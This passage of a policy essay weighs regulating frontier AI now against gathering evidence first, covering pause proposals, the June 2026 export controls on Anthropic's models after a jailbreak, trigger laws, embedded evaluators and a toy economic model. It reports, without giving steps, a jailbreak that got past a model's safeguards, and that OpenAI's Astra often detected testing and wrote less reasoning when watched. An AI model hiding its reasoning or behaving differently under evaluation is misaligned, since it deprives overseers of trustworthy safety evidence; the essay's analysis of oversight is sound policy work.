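The resemblance is a good reason to be suspicious, but people who sincerely want better evidence use the same words. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single camp. Their criticism of vagueness is stronger. Bommasani and colleagues set a taxonomy of risks as one milestone, but a large taxonomy already existed, so a government could not tell when it had reached the milestone or what to do next.

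By 2025, Bommasani's group had moved much closer to its critics' position. It acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries had exploited uncertainty, and said governments should not stay idle while evidence was scarce. It wanted policy to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who examine models in good faith. It also listed its members' ties to industry.

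Both groups would now use policy to produce evidence, so they disagree mainly about limits on what companies may build or release. Bommasani's group wants to know how much danger AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. Casper's group accepts that ignorance can justify postponing such limits, so its paper is a strong argument for early disclosure rules but a much weaker one for early limits.

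Demanding evidence before regulating is most likely to cause endless delay when no one specifies how much evidence would be enough. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the risks that AI adds. Taken literally, this standard could postpone new rules forever, because the technology keeps changing.

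### Pausing before the details are in

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, would support rules based on less detailed information than almost anyone else in this debate would. In July 2026, it proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause in frontier research, with cooperation between the United States and China.

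In December, Lifland (2026) restated the group's position in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to convince China that the United States is serious. The group thinks governments should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail because China's government is determined to race, development should resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

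Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe. He thinks the work requires many years of slowdown and America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States probably can't slow down for long enough by itself. He also thinks milder measures gain too little time. Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The group estimates from its own modelling that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, though with wide uncertainty.

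A general pause applies to every developer, whatever its tests show, so the regulator doesn't have to measure how dangerous each model is. A government that wants to stop only the dangerous models must decide which ones they are, and Lifland expects those decisions to be contested, given the current state of the science. Under a general pause, someone still has to check that the research has stopped, and Lifland also supports mandatory testing and embedded evaluators.

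Ending the pause would take far more information than starting it. The group wants to prevent anyone from building the most dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. Unless governments agree in advance on what counts as high confidence, a pause could continue indefinitely, just as an open-ended demand for evidence could.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he doesn't want to lose the technology's benefits. He also believes that companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland's answer to the worry about China is that the pause is a step towards a deal and that his plan includes a fallback. But the United States would still give up part of its lead before it knew whether China would agree.

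Pausing frontier research would also be an enormously expensive mistake if the danger were small. So the regulator needs to be very confident that the overall danger is large, though it can do without details about particular models.

### The export controls of June 2026

The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic were an example of a blunt intervention. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against such use, went to the public. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either version, whether abroad or in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

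Officials already knew something about the models. Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable and heard no objection, a source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Government testers had worked with the company for nearly two years. Before the release, the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had also lost some of the government's trust by giving about 50 organisations access to an earlier version of Mythos without first getting them approved.

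The situation changed when Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary about it on Thursday 11 June. At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

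The two sides disagree about whether the government had to act so abruptly. White House adviser David Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they imposed the controls reluctantly after he refused, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was simple and that people could do the same with other models.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, later told Congress that the decision rested on a risk evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order. His answers leave it unclear whether anyone in government had tried to reproduce Amazon's result before the letter went out.

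Over the next two weeks, the company and the government examined Amazon's report together. The technique had led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If that is correct, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere.

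Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the conclusion had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at the company's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic also said CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for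 testing them. In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

Supporters of early rules can say that the order worked. Officials took a day to impose it, and less than three weeks later they had a tighter safeguard and a promise of better access. The threat of restrictions may also influence other companies. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share a model with the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can restrict their models if they don't take part, S&P Global reported. Hatheway had found this kind of consequence missing in May.

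Supporters of gathering information first can reply that the most useful test, trying Amazon's technique on older models, required only permission to query them. Officials could have asked for that before shutting down a product that, by Anthropic's account, had gone out to hundreds of millions of people.

Better information would not have made the order much more precise, though, because officials were using the wrong kind of law. They worried about what attackers could do with the models, but export controls restrict people by nationality. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that governments designed these controls for goods, software and technical information that cross borders. A model like Fable stays on American servers while people around the world use it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI,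 told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". A law written for AI could have let officials require a fix to one safeguard and leave the rest of the service running.

Nobody knows whether the order, which took Fable offline for 18 days, prevented an attack. The case is also a poor test of the rules-first view. Supporters of that view want public rules for every frontier developer and a regular way to revise them. But Lutnick's order applied only to Anthropic and ended through private talks, while the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model only to approved partners, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Even Ball, who was warning by September that people could lose control of AI, had called the June order "cartoonish".

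The government also lifted the controls without a general standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before it intervenes. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their draft would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily other people could find it.

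## The case for requiring access first and setting limits by trigger

The jailbreak score that Anthropic and its partners began drafting would have been more useful before June 2026 than after, because officials could have compared Amazon's report with a known standard instead of deciding within a day how alarmed to be. Some people want such standards in law before anyone needs them. They think the first binding rule should require AI companies to give outside evaluators access. The same law would also contain stricter duties, each taking effect only when someone observes a condition written in advance, called a trigger.

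This middle position agrees with the rules-first view that a government should legislate now, and with the information-first view that limits on training and release should wait for evidence. It differs from waiting because the legislature decides in advance what evidence would trigger limits and what those limits would be.

### How a trigger law would work

In the testing case, the regulator might start by requiring every developer above a compute threshold to give outside testers ten business days with a new model and show them the developer's own test results. Anthropic proposed a similar duty in June 2026. Its framework for legislation would give the largest developers six months to hire at least one independent evaluator, as The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

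The testers then need to agree on what counts as a severe fault. If one team counts every odd answer and another counts only answers that would help someone build a weapon, the regulator can't compare their results. Once the testers have a shared definition, they record the date they find each severe fault.

The trigger could use those dates. For example, if testers at two companies find a new severe fault in the last two days of a ten-day test, the required test period would rise to 20 days for all companies. Late discoveries suggest that more faults remain, so regulators would have a reason to extend testing without having to predict what those faults will be.

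The law also has to specify the consequence of meeting a trigger, so officials don't have to improvise one. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives a harsher example. If a model can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate, its developer must obtain particular safety certifications before developing or deploying it further.

Finally, the regulator reviews the rule, perhaps once a year. If the longer tests found nothing that shorter ones would have missed, the regulator cuts the period back to ten days.

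A company faces the 20 days only if testers find a severe fault late in a test. The 20 days then begin without a second vote in the legislature, which could take years.

### Preparing for limits without agreeing that they are needed

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, made an early case for acting on provisional conditions. AI companies had begun to publish if-then commitments, which are promises to take certain precautions if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Many of these were vague, and Google DeepMind described its own as exploratory. Karnofsky thought that was acceptable in a first attempt. Nobody can quantify the risk that AI will help someone make a biological weapon the way American nuclear regulators quantify the risk of damage to a reactor's core. Researchers would have to know whom AI would help, with which weapons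 and by how much, and they may not find out until such systems exist. He thought mature methods could take decades to develop.

He therefore wanted companies to develop precautions as they develop software, by releasing an early version, looking for problems and revising it. He suggested that critics ask how often a company revises its commitments and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed, rather than concentrate on the first version's lack of rigour. Policymakers could encourage this process without imposing detailed rules or waiting for the science to mature.

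But a company that can revise its own promises can also weaken them. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). If the conditions were set in law, they could still be revised regularly, as Karnofsky wanted, but a company could not change them on its own in response to a rival's lower standards.

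In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked the U.S. government to help with the preparation in an open letter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warned that AI research might soon be automated and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted the government to back work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research.

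People could therefore sign without thinking that the evidence already justified a slowdown, as Mowshowitz pointed out. OpenAI's Dean Ball didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but he signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for one. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By one count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the tools, but it contains no condition under which a government should use them.

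Fist and Khan took up that question in August for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They found real evidence that AI was getting better at AI research. In one safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with similar time improved it by 23%. It was much less clear how much automation would speed up overall progress, because shortages of computing power or diminishing returns could hold it back.

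With that uncertainty in mind, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, proposed a form of pacing with two parts. The government would first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They were not certain that the benefits of pacing outweighed the costs, but they argued that without preparation the option would not exist. They set five criteria for anything the government does in the meantime:

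- It should target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research proves unlikely or harmless.
- It should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

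The third criterion resembles the rules-first argument for duties that are worth having at any level of risk. Many of the recommendations concern information. Fist and colleagues want Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require companies to report incidents, disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, and publish the principles they train their models to follow. They also want the government to get better at understanding and responding to automated research. A trigger depends on that ability, because a threshold has no effect if nobody in government can interpret the measurements.

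However, they would let companies decide whether to publish how far their research is automated. A threshold for automated research depends on that information, so a government that took this advice would need to get it another way, perhaps through confidential reports or evaluators inside the companies.

### Where Amodei places the evaluators

Amodei set out three steps in September 2026. In the first, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Outsiders would confirm that companies had taken enough time to make their models safe.

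He considered embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment, but he didn't require the steps to come strictly in order, and he expected some to be much harder than others. He started with evaluators partly because Anthropic could admit them without anyone else's agreement. He also asked governments to require its competitors to admit them.

Laws take time, he wrote, so companies should set voluntary standards alongside regulation, a process that "will go better with the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators", as quoted by The Indian Express. So he treated access as a help to agreement and enforcement, and did not argue that governments should delay legislation until the evaluators had reported.

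The evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and mostly the same permissions as Anthropic's internal risk teams. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The company could remove sensitive information but not a finding that merely made it look bad. This matters for limits set by trigger because a regulator needs to hear about a dangerous result even when the company would prefer to keep it quiet. Amodei wrote that the evaluators had started work by the end of November.

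Infobae objected that Anthropic's only unilateral promise was to let others watch it, and that watching a company doesn't slow it down. That was true of the September plan. Anthropic later delayed a major stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland estimated that this would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure he considered somewhat too low. Karpf added that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has an obvious reason to slow down only if its rivals must do so too, which is another argument for writing the limits into law.

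Companies would also have legal trouble setting limits among themselves. Holland & Knight warned that American courts could treat an agreement among competitors to slow development as a restriction on output. If judges saw it as only that, the safety motive probably wouldn't make it legal. A trigger in a statute avoids much of this problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals.

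Amodei would begin with narrow agreements between countries, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A speed limit on AI-run research would come later. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, gives reasons to doubt that such a limit could work. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Later treaties capped missiles, which satellites could count. But from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one where it is answering questions about recipes.

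Evaluators working inside an AI company can see more than a satellite can, so the comparison is a weaker objection to a domestic trigger. It is still a serious objection to an international trigger, unless China's government also lets inspectors in.

### What would happen once a trigger is met

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. He described three possible mechanisms. Input limits would reduce the computing power and other resources that companies put into developing AI. Safety gates would require a company to meet a standard before developing a model further. Speed limits would cap progress over a given period. He would combine all three in sequence.

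A trigger could lead to either a safety gate or a speed limit, but the two address different fears. A regulator worried about one model's hacking ability would choose a safety gate. A speed limit would better suit a regulator worried that hospitals and banks can't repair their software as fast as new models find flaws in it, since a model could pass every safety test and still arrive before they were ready. Leicht therefore distinguishes pacing from safety legislation. Someone could oppose heavy safety requirements and still favour pacing, because slower progress gives society time to adapt and makes a crackdown less likely.

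He also gives a good reason to settle the details early. He expects American politicians to become alarmed at the speed of progress, and he thinks that if nobody has a clever mechanism ready, they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a company or two or banning the release of new models. The order against Anthropic in June had already shown how quickly this could happen.

Speed also affects how often someone must check whether the trigger has been met. Some bills in Congress call their oversight continuous but rely on regular reports, and Leicht wonders what could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. A company that filed its measurements every three months could cross a threshold in the first week and stay past it for twelve weeks before reporting it. Embedded evaluators could check much more often, though Leicht suspects that even they would fail to keep up if AI systems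 were rapidly building their own successors.

### Writing the condition

The framework Anthropic published in June contains a well-specified trigger. Its duties would apply to a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic steps of arithmetic in training) and either earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder. An auditor with the training records and the accounts could tell whether a company had met these thresholds, and two auditors would probably agree.

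But these numbers measure the size of a company and its model, which is only a rough guide to danger. Anthropic expected dangerous models to need less computing power over time, so it proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing them with measures of capability.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, targets the danger more directly but is much vaguer. As Fist and colleagues quote it, a developer would have to report on an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research, among other activities. A company could argue for months about how much acceleration is material. It could also argue that the requirement doesn't cover a model that speeds up research only when an engineer asks it to.

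That vagueness is tolerable in a bill that requires only a report, because a company unsure whether it qualifies can file one with little effort. It would be far more harmful in a rule that halted training, because the company would have a strong reason to contest the wording in court. The waiting period that Amodei suggested in November is vague in this way, since it would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". When Lifland estimated how much it would slow progress, he generously assumed that it covered every small improvement. If companies could decide what was significant, the delay would be shorter than he estimated.

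Computing power and money are easy to count, but people fear what a model can do, and in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. A legislature can use computing power to decide which developers must admit evaluators, and the evaluators' tests to decide whether stricter duties follow. The tests need much more care, because a mistake in them could halt a safe model or allow the release of an unsafe one, while a mistake in the computing threshold would at worst admit evaluators to some harmless companies or miss a small dangerous one.

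### Declaring the condition met

Someone has to announce that a model has reached the trigger. The developer knows the most about its own model but loses money if it makes the announcement. Embedded evaluators have less of a conflict of interest, but they depend on the company's daily cooperation, and the company may resent a team whose report can stop its next release. A government agency has the legal authority but may lack the knowledge, and its officials answer to politicians who may have strong views about a particular company.

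A sensible rule would have evaluators report the measurement and require the agency to act on it within a fixed number of days, unless the agency published its reasons for rejecting it. This would leave less room for the kind of private negotiation that ended the June restrictions, but it would also put great pressure on the evaluators, who would know what their result would trigger.

Companies can also influence the measurement. In the testing case, a developer could give the testers slow connections so that they find fewer faults before the tenth day. Leicht thinks input limits look fairly easy to game. A company might, for example, record research as work for customers. In December, Mowshowitz doubted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to manipulate. He noted that Anthropic had written a separate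 safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 while keeping its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

A model can distort the measurement without help from its developer. Rodriguez reports that before OpenAI released Astra, testers found that about half the time it could tell it was being tested. When told that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

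A trigger that requires proof of danger would not have taken effect, because the testers had no such proof, while a safety gate that requires proof of safety would have made Astra wait. A law on triggers must therefore specify what happens when a test is inconclusive, and that rule may matter more than the threshold itself. If inconclusive results allow a release, a developer benefits from tests that don't work. If they block it, and most advanced models can recognise tests, the trigger becomes a general halt until researchers invent better tests.

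That second choice brings the middle position close to the pause that Lifland wants. He supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but he would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than wait for models to reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Officials could apply such a cap without first determining what each model can do. They would still need access to check which computers were doing research and which were serving customers.

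Others on the rules-first side reject waiting for any condition. After Amodei's November proposals, Representative Greg Casar wrote that "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and pointed to a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A permanent ban on superintelligence would settle the consequence in advance, but officials enforcing it would still need a way to tell when a system was too powerful, preferably before a company finished building it.

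Supporters of information first can also object that a trigger is still a rule written without enough information, even if it takes effect later. A trigger written in 2024 might have covered biology and missed hacking. The yearly review helps somewhat, since the regulator could add a new danger without starting again, but it also gives companies a yearly chance to lobby for a higher threshold. A legislature could limit that by letting the regulator add or tighten conditions quickly while requiring published evidence and a longer process to relax them. This would favour caution, which makes sense if late limits do much more damage than early ones.

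The middle position also faces the political risk that legislators will pass the duty of access and drop the trigger. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warned that a weak law can be as harmful as none if it makes the industry look supervised and stops states from going further. In 2019, several technology companies went from resisting rules on facial recognition to saying they supported them. Washington State then passed a Microsoft-backed law that provided for optional audits and consultation, although many campaigners had wanted to ban police from using the technology.

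Their example concerns audits that companies could refuse, so it is weaker evidence against compulsory access. But under a law that only requires access, evaluators who find a danger can do little except publish it, and the legislature would then have to start debating limits from scratch. Passing the trigger for limits in the same act as the access requirement would prevent this, provided the act also names the agency that must respond and funds it to do so.

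## A simple model of when information is worth waiting for

A legislature that requires AI companies to admit evaluators could impose a limit in the same act, or it could wait a year to see what the evaluators find. The better choice depends mainly on whether a rough limit would do more good than harm during that year. The model below compares these choices for the testing case. All its numbers are invented, so the results illustrate how the two views differ and are not estimates about AI.

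### A rule set without information

The regulator has to choose x, the number of weeks that outside testers get with a new AI model before its release. The right number is t, which the regulator doesn't know. If testers get too little time, dangerous faults reach the public, and if they get too much, useful products come late. The example treats these mistakes as equally bad, so society loses (x − t)² points each year whether x is too low or too high. Being six weeks off means a loss of 36 points, and being 12 weeks off means a loss of 144.

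If there is no rule, x = 0. A rule of any length costs a further F points a year for inspectors, lawyers and the company staff who handle the paperwork.

Let m be the average of t's possible values, and let s² be their variance, which measures how widely they spread around m. Without a rule, the expected yearly loss is the average of t², which equals m² + s². With a rule set at m, it is s² + F. The rule therefore reduces the expected yearly loss by m² − F.

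If m² is larger than F, the regulator should have a rule even though it knows only the average, and information will make that rule more precise. If m² is smaller than F, a rule based on the average does more harm than good. The regulator might still gain by regulating only when t turns out to be large, but it needs information first.

Suppose that t is either 0 or 12 weeks, with equal chance. New AI models either contain nothing that testers would catch or need 12 weeks of testing. A rule set at the average, six weeks, is wrong by six weeks in both cases and loses 36 points. Having no rule loses either 0 or 144 points, which averages 72. The six-week rule therefore gains 36 points before subtracting its running cost, F. It gains 16 points a year if F is 20 and loses 14 if F is 50.

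A fully informed regulator would have no rule when t is 0 and a 12-week rule when t is 12. It would gain nothing in the first case and 144 − F in the second, for an average of 62 a year at F = 20 and 47 at F = 50.

At F = 20, the rules-first view is right about the example. The regulator should impose six weeks now and adjust the length later. At F = 50, it should not regulate without information. Yet full information is worth almost the same in both cases. When F is 20, it raises the yearly gain from 16 to 62. When F is 50, it raises the gain from zero to 47, since an uninformed regulator would have no rule. Showing that access would be very valuable therefore doesn't show that it should come first.

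The two sides could also agree about F but disagree about the order because they estimate the danger differently. If the chance that t is 12 is p, the average t is 12p weeks. A blunt rule is worth having once p is above about 37% at F = 20, or about 59% at F = 50. At F = 50, a person who puts p at 65% would regulate at once, while one who puts it at 50% would want to look first.

Squared losses are a standard simplification in economics. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman used curves of this kind to compare setting a quantity with setting a price as ways of controlling an activity such as pollution. He took the need for regulation as given. Under that assumption, the regulator incurs F whatever it learns, and information only removes the error s², which is worth 36 points a year here, so the claim that access only makes regulation more precise is correct. But in AI, people disagree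 about whether regulation is needed, so the assumption presupposes an answer to their dispute. Weitzman also assumed that the planners had already gathered as much information as they feasibly could, so his analysis gives little help to a regulator deciding whether to wait for more.

### Reports that are sometimes wrong

Evaluators won't give the regulator full information. Suppose they report either danger or no danger and are right 80% of the time in both cases.

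After a report of danger, the chance that t is 12 rises from 50% to 80%, the best setting is 9.6 weeks, and a rule gains about 92 − F. After a reassuring report, the best setting is 2.4 weeks, and a rule would gain less than six points before subtracting its running cost, so the regulator does better without one. Reports of danger arrive half the time, so the average gain is about 36 at F = 20 and 21 at F = 50.

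| Yearly gain over having no rule | F = 20 | F = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week rule, no information | 16 | −14 |
| Best choice with reports that are right 80% of the time | 36 | 21 |
| Best choice with full information | 62 | 47 |

One wrong report in five therefore removes more than half of the value of the information, at either cost. The loss is this large partly because errors are squared. A false report of danger leads the regulator to impose nearly ten weeks of testing on a harmless product, and a false reassurance leads it to leave a dangerous one untested.

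The information-first view needs better evaluators than the rules-first view does, because a regulator that waits for evidence before acting needs evidence strong enough to change its decision. If evaluators are right only 55% of the time, a report of danger raises the best setting from 6 weeks to 6.6. At F = 50, a 6.6-week rule is still worse than no rule, so no report would change what the regulator does, and the evaluators' work is worth nothing. At F = 20, the regulator already has a rule and can adjust it slightly in response to a report, which is worth a fraction of a point.

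### Waiting a year

Now suppose the regulator plans over five years and receives full information at the end of the first year, whether or not it has imposed a rule. It can impose a six-week rule now and revise it after a year, impose a permanent six-week rule now, or wait and then regulate only if t turns out to be 12.

At F = 20, the revisable rule gains 16 in the first year and 62 in each of the next four, or 264 in all. Waiting gains nothing in the first year and 248 over the next four. The permanent rule gains 16 a year, or 80 over the five years.

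| Gain over five years | F = 20 | F = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week rule now, revised after a year | 264 | 174 |
| No rule for a year, then an informed choice | 248 | 188 |
| Permanent six-week rule | 80 | −70 |

The early rule leads by 16 when F is 20 and trails by 14 when F is 50, which is what the blunt rule gains or loses in its one uninformed year. Both regulators learn and do the same things afterwards, so the quality of the later information doesn't affect which of them does better. With the 80% reports instead of full information, the totals would shrink but the gaps would stay the same. As long as a rule can be revised and the information comes anyway, a regulator can decide whether to regulate first by asking only whether the blunt rule is worth having on its own merits.

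If nobody can revise the rule, the prospect of learning more is a strong reason to wait. Economists developed this argument for decisions about nature. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a plan to run a ring road around Paris through public forests, which the city could not restore after cutting them down. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

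Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher reached a similar result in the same year. They assumed that information about the consequences of developing a piece of land would arrive over time, whether or not anyone developed it. A planner who ignores the prospect of learning more undervalues leaving the land alone. Arrow and Fisher called the missing value quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain it in *Quasi-Option Value* as a shadow tax that would lead such a planner to the right decision.

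Suppose F = 20 and a regulator ignores the fact that it will learn something next year. It expects to gain 80 points from a permanent testing rule now and 64 from the same rule a year later, so it acts now to gain the extra 16. But a regulator that waits can use what it learns, which raises the gain from waiting to 248. The difference between 248 and 64, or 184 points, is the quasi-option value, and this is the tax on the permanent rule. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) gives the general rule for businesses, which is that a company should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. By the same test, the regulator should wait, because a year's delay loses 16 points and the information is worth 184.

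Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, which governments should then weigh against its costs as usual, so they did not rule out irreversible actions. If the information took four years to arrive, the regulator in the example would gain only 62 points by waiting, fewer than the 80 it would gain even from the permanent rule.

Most laws fall between the revisable and the permanent rule, since a legislature might amend them but often doesn't. At F = 20, if a legislature that waits is certain to act on what it learns, the early rule is better only when the chance of revision is above about 91%. Few legislatures are that reliable, which looks like a serious problem for the rules-first view.

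However, a legislature that is slow to amend laws is usually slow to pass them too. Suppose it is as likely to revise an early rule as to pass a first rule after waiting. Whatever that probability is, the early rule does better at F = 20, because a mediocre rule stays in place if the legislature doesn't act, whereas waiting would leave no rule at all. At F = 50, waiting always does better, because an early rule does harm until it is revised. So the difficulty of changing laws supports waiting at F = 20 only if amending a law is considerably harder than passing one.

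### When only a rule produces the information

So far, the regulator has learned the right setting without doing anything. If only a rule can produce the information, a regulator that waits gains nothing and still doesn't know the right setting after five years. An uninformed early rule at F = 50 is bad in itself, but it becomes worthwhile because the regulator learns from it. It loses 14 points in the first year, gains 47 in each of the next four, and ends 174 ahead.

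Fisher and Hanemann called this dependent learning. They agreed with critics of the original theory that dependent learning strengthens the case for acting early, but thought it was less common than people assumed. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. For any claim of dependent learning, they would ask whether the information comes only from acting, and how much action it takes to get it.

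Asking how much action is needed to learn something is especially useful for AI, because the regulator may not need to impose six weeks of testing to learn how much testing is needed. Suppose it can learn the same thing from a duty to admit evaluators, with no minimum testing period, and that this duty loses five points in the first year. At F = 50, the duty followed by an informed choice gains 183 points, compared with 174 for the blunt rule. It remains the better choice as long as the first-year loss is less than 14 points. At F = 20, the duty by itself is always worse than the six-week rule, because it gives up the 16 points the rule would have gained in the meantime.

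The middle position (access first, and limits only when a trigger is met) is therefore best in the example when a blunt limit isn't worth having on its own and the information won't arrive without a legal duty. If the information would arrive anyway, the regulator doesn't need the duty, and if the blunt limit is worth having, the regulator should add it at once.

A limit on AI use can also prevent a regulator from learning. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, modeled a government that learns about AI's harms by watching people use it. Wider use makes any harm more likely to be discovered. Gans found that the chance to learn is a reason to adopt AI faster if the government can withdraw it after discovering harm.

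To illustrate his argument, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 4 in each period. A government that ignored what it might learn would refuse to adopt it, because the expected damage of 1.2 exceeds the benefit. But full adoption in the first period would reveal whether AI is harmful. There is a 70% chance that it isn't, and the government could then gain the benefit of 1 in the second period. If the government values the second period at 90% of the first, that chance is worth 0.63, which exceeds the expected first-period loss of 0.2.

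This works only if the government can withdraw AI after the first period. If it could not, the same full adoption would lose 0.38 in total. Gans found that when adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimistic government more cautious, while a mildly pessimistic one may still want some early use to learn more.

A long test period before release therefore holds back the evidence that would show the regulator whether the delay was necessary. Evaluators can replace some of that evidence with what Gans calls lab learning, in which researchers discover harms without putting the technology on the market. He expects lab learning to work best when a product behaves in use as it did in the laboratory, as many medicines do. It works less well for harms that depend on how people change their behaviour. Testers could check whether a chatbot will write a student's essay, but they could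 hardly learn in a few weeks whether a generation of students will stop trying to write.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Because keeping options open is valuable, an irreversible rule is a reason to wait and irreversible harm is a reason to act early. The OECD likewise notes that either a policy's costs or the benefits it protects may be irreversible.

In the example with F = 50 and full information after a year, waiting was ahead by 14 points. Now suppose that a tenth of any harm from too little testing in the first year recurs in each of the next four years, as it might if thieves used a dangerous AI model to steal medical records, which nobody can make secret again. If t is 12, a year without a rule does 144 points of harm in that year and another 57.6 later. With a six-week rule, those figures fall to 36 and 14.4. Since the danger is real only half the time, the rule prevents 21.6 points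 of later harm on average. This more than covers the 14-point deficit, so the early rule now leads by almost eight points.

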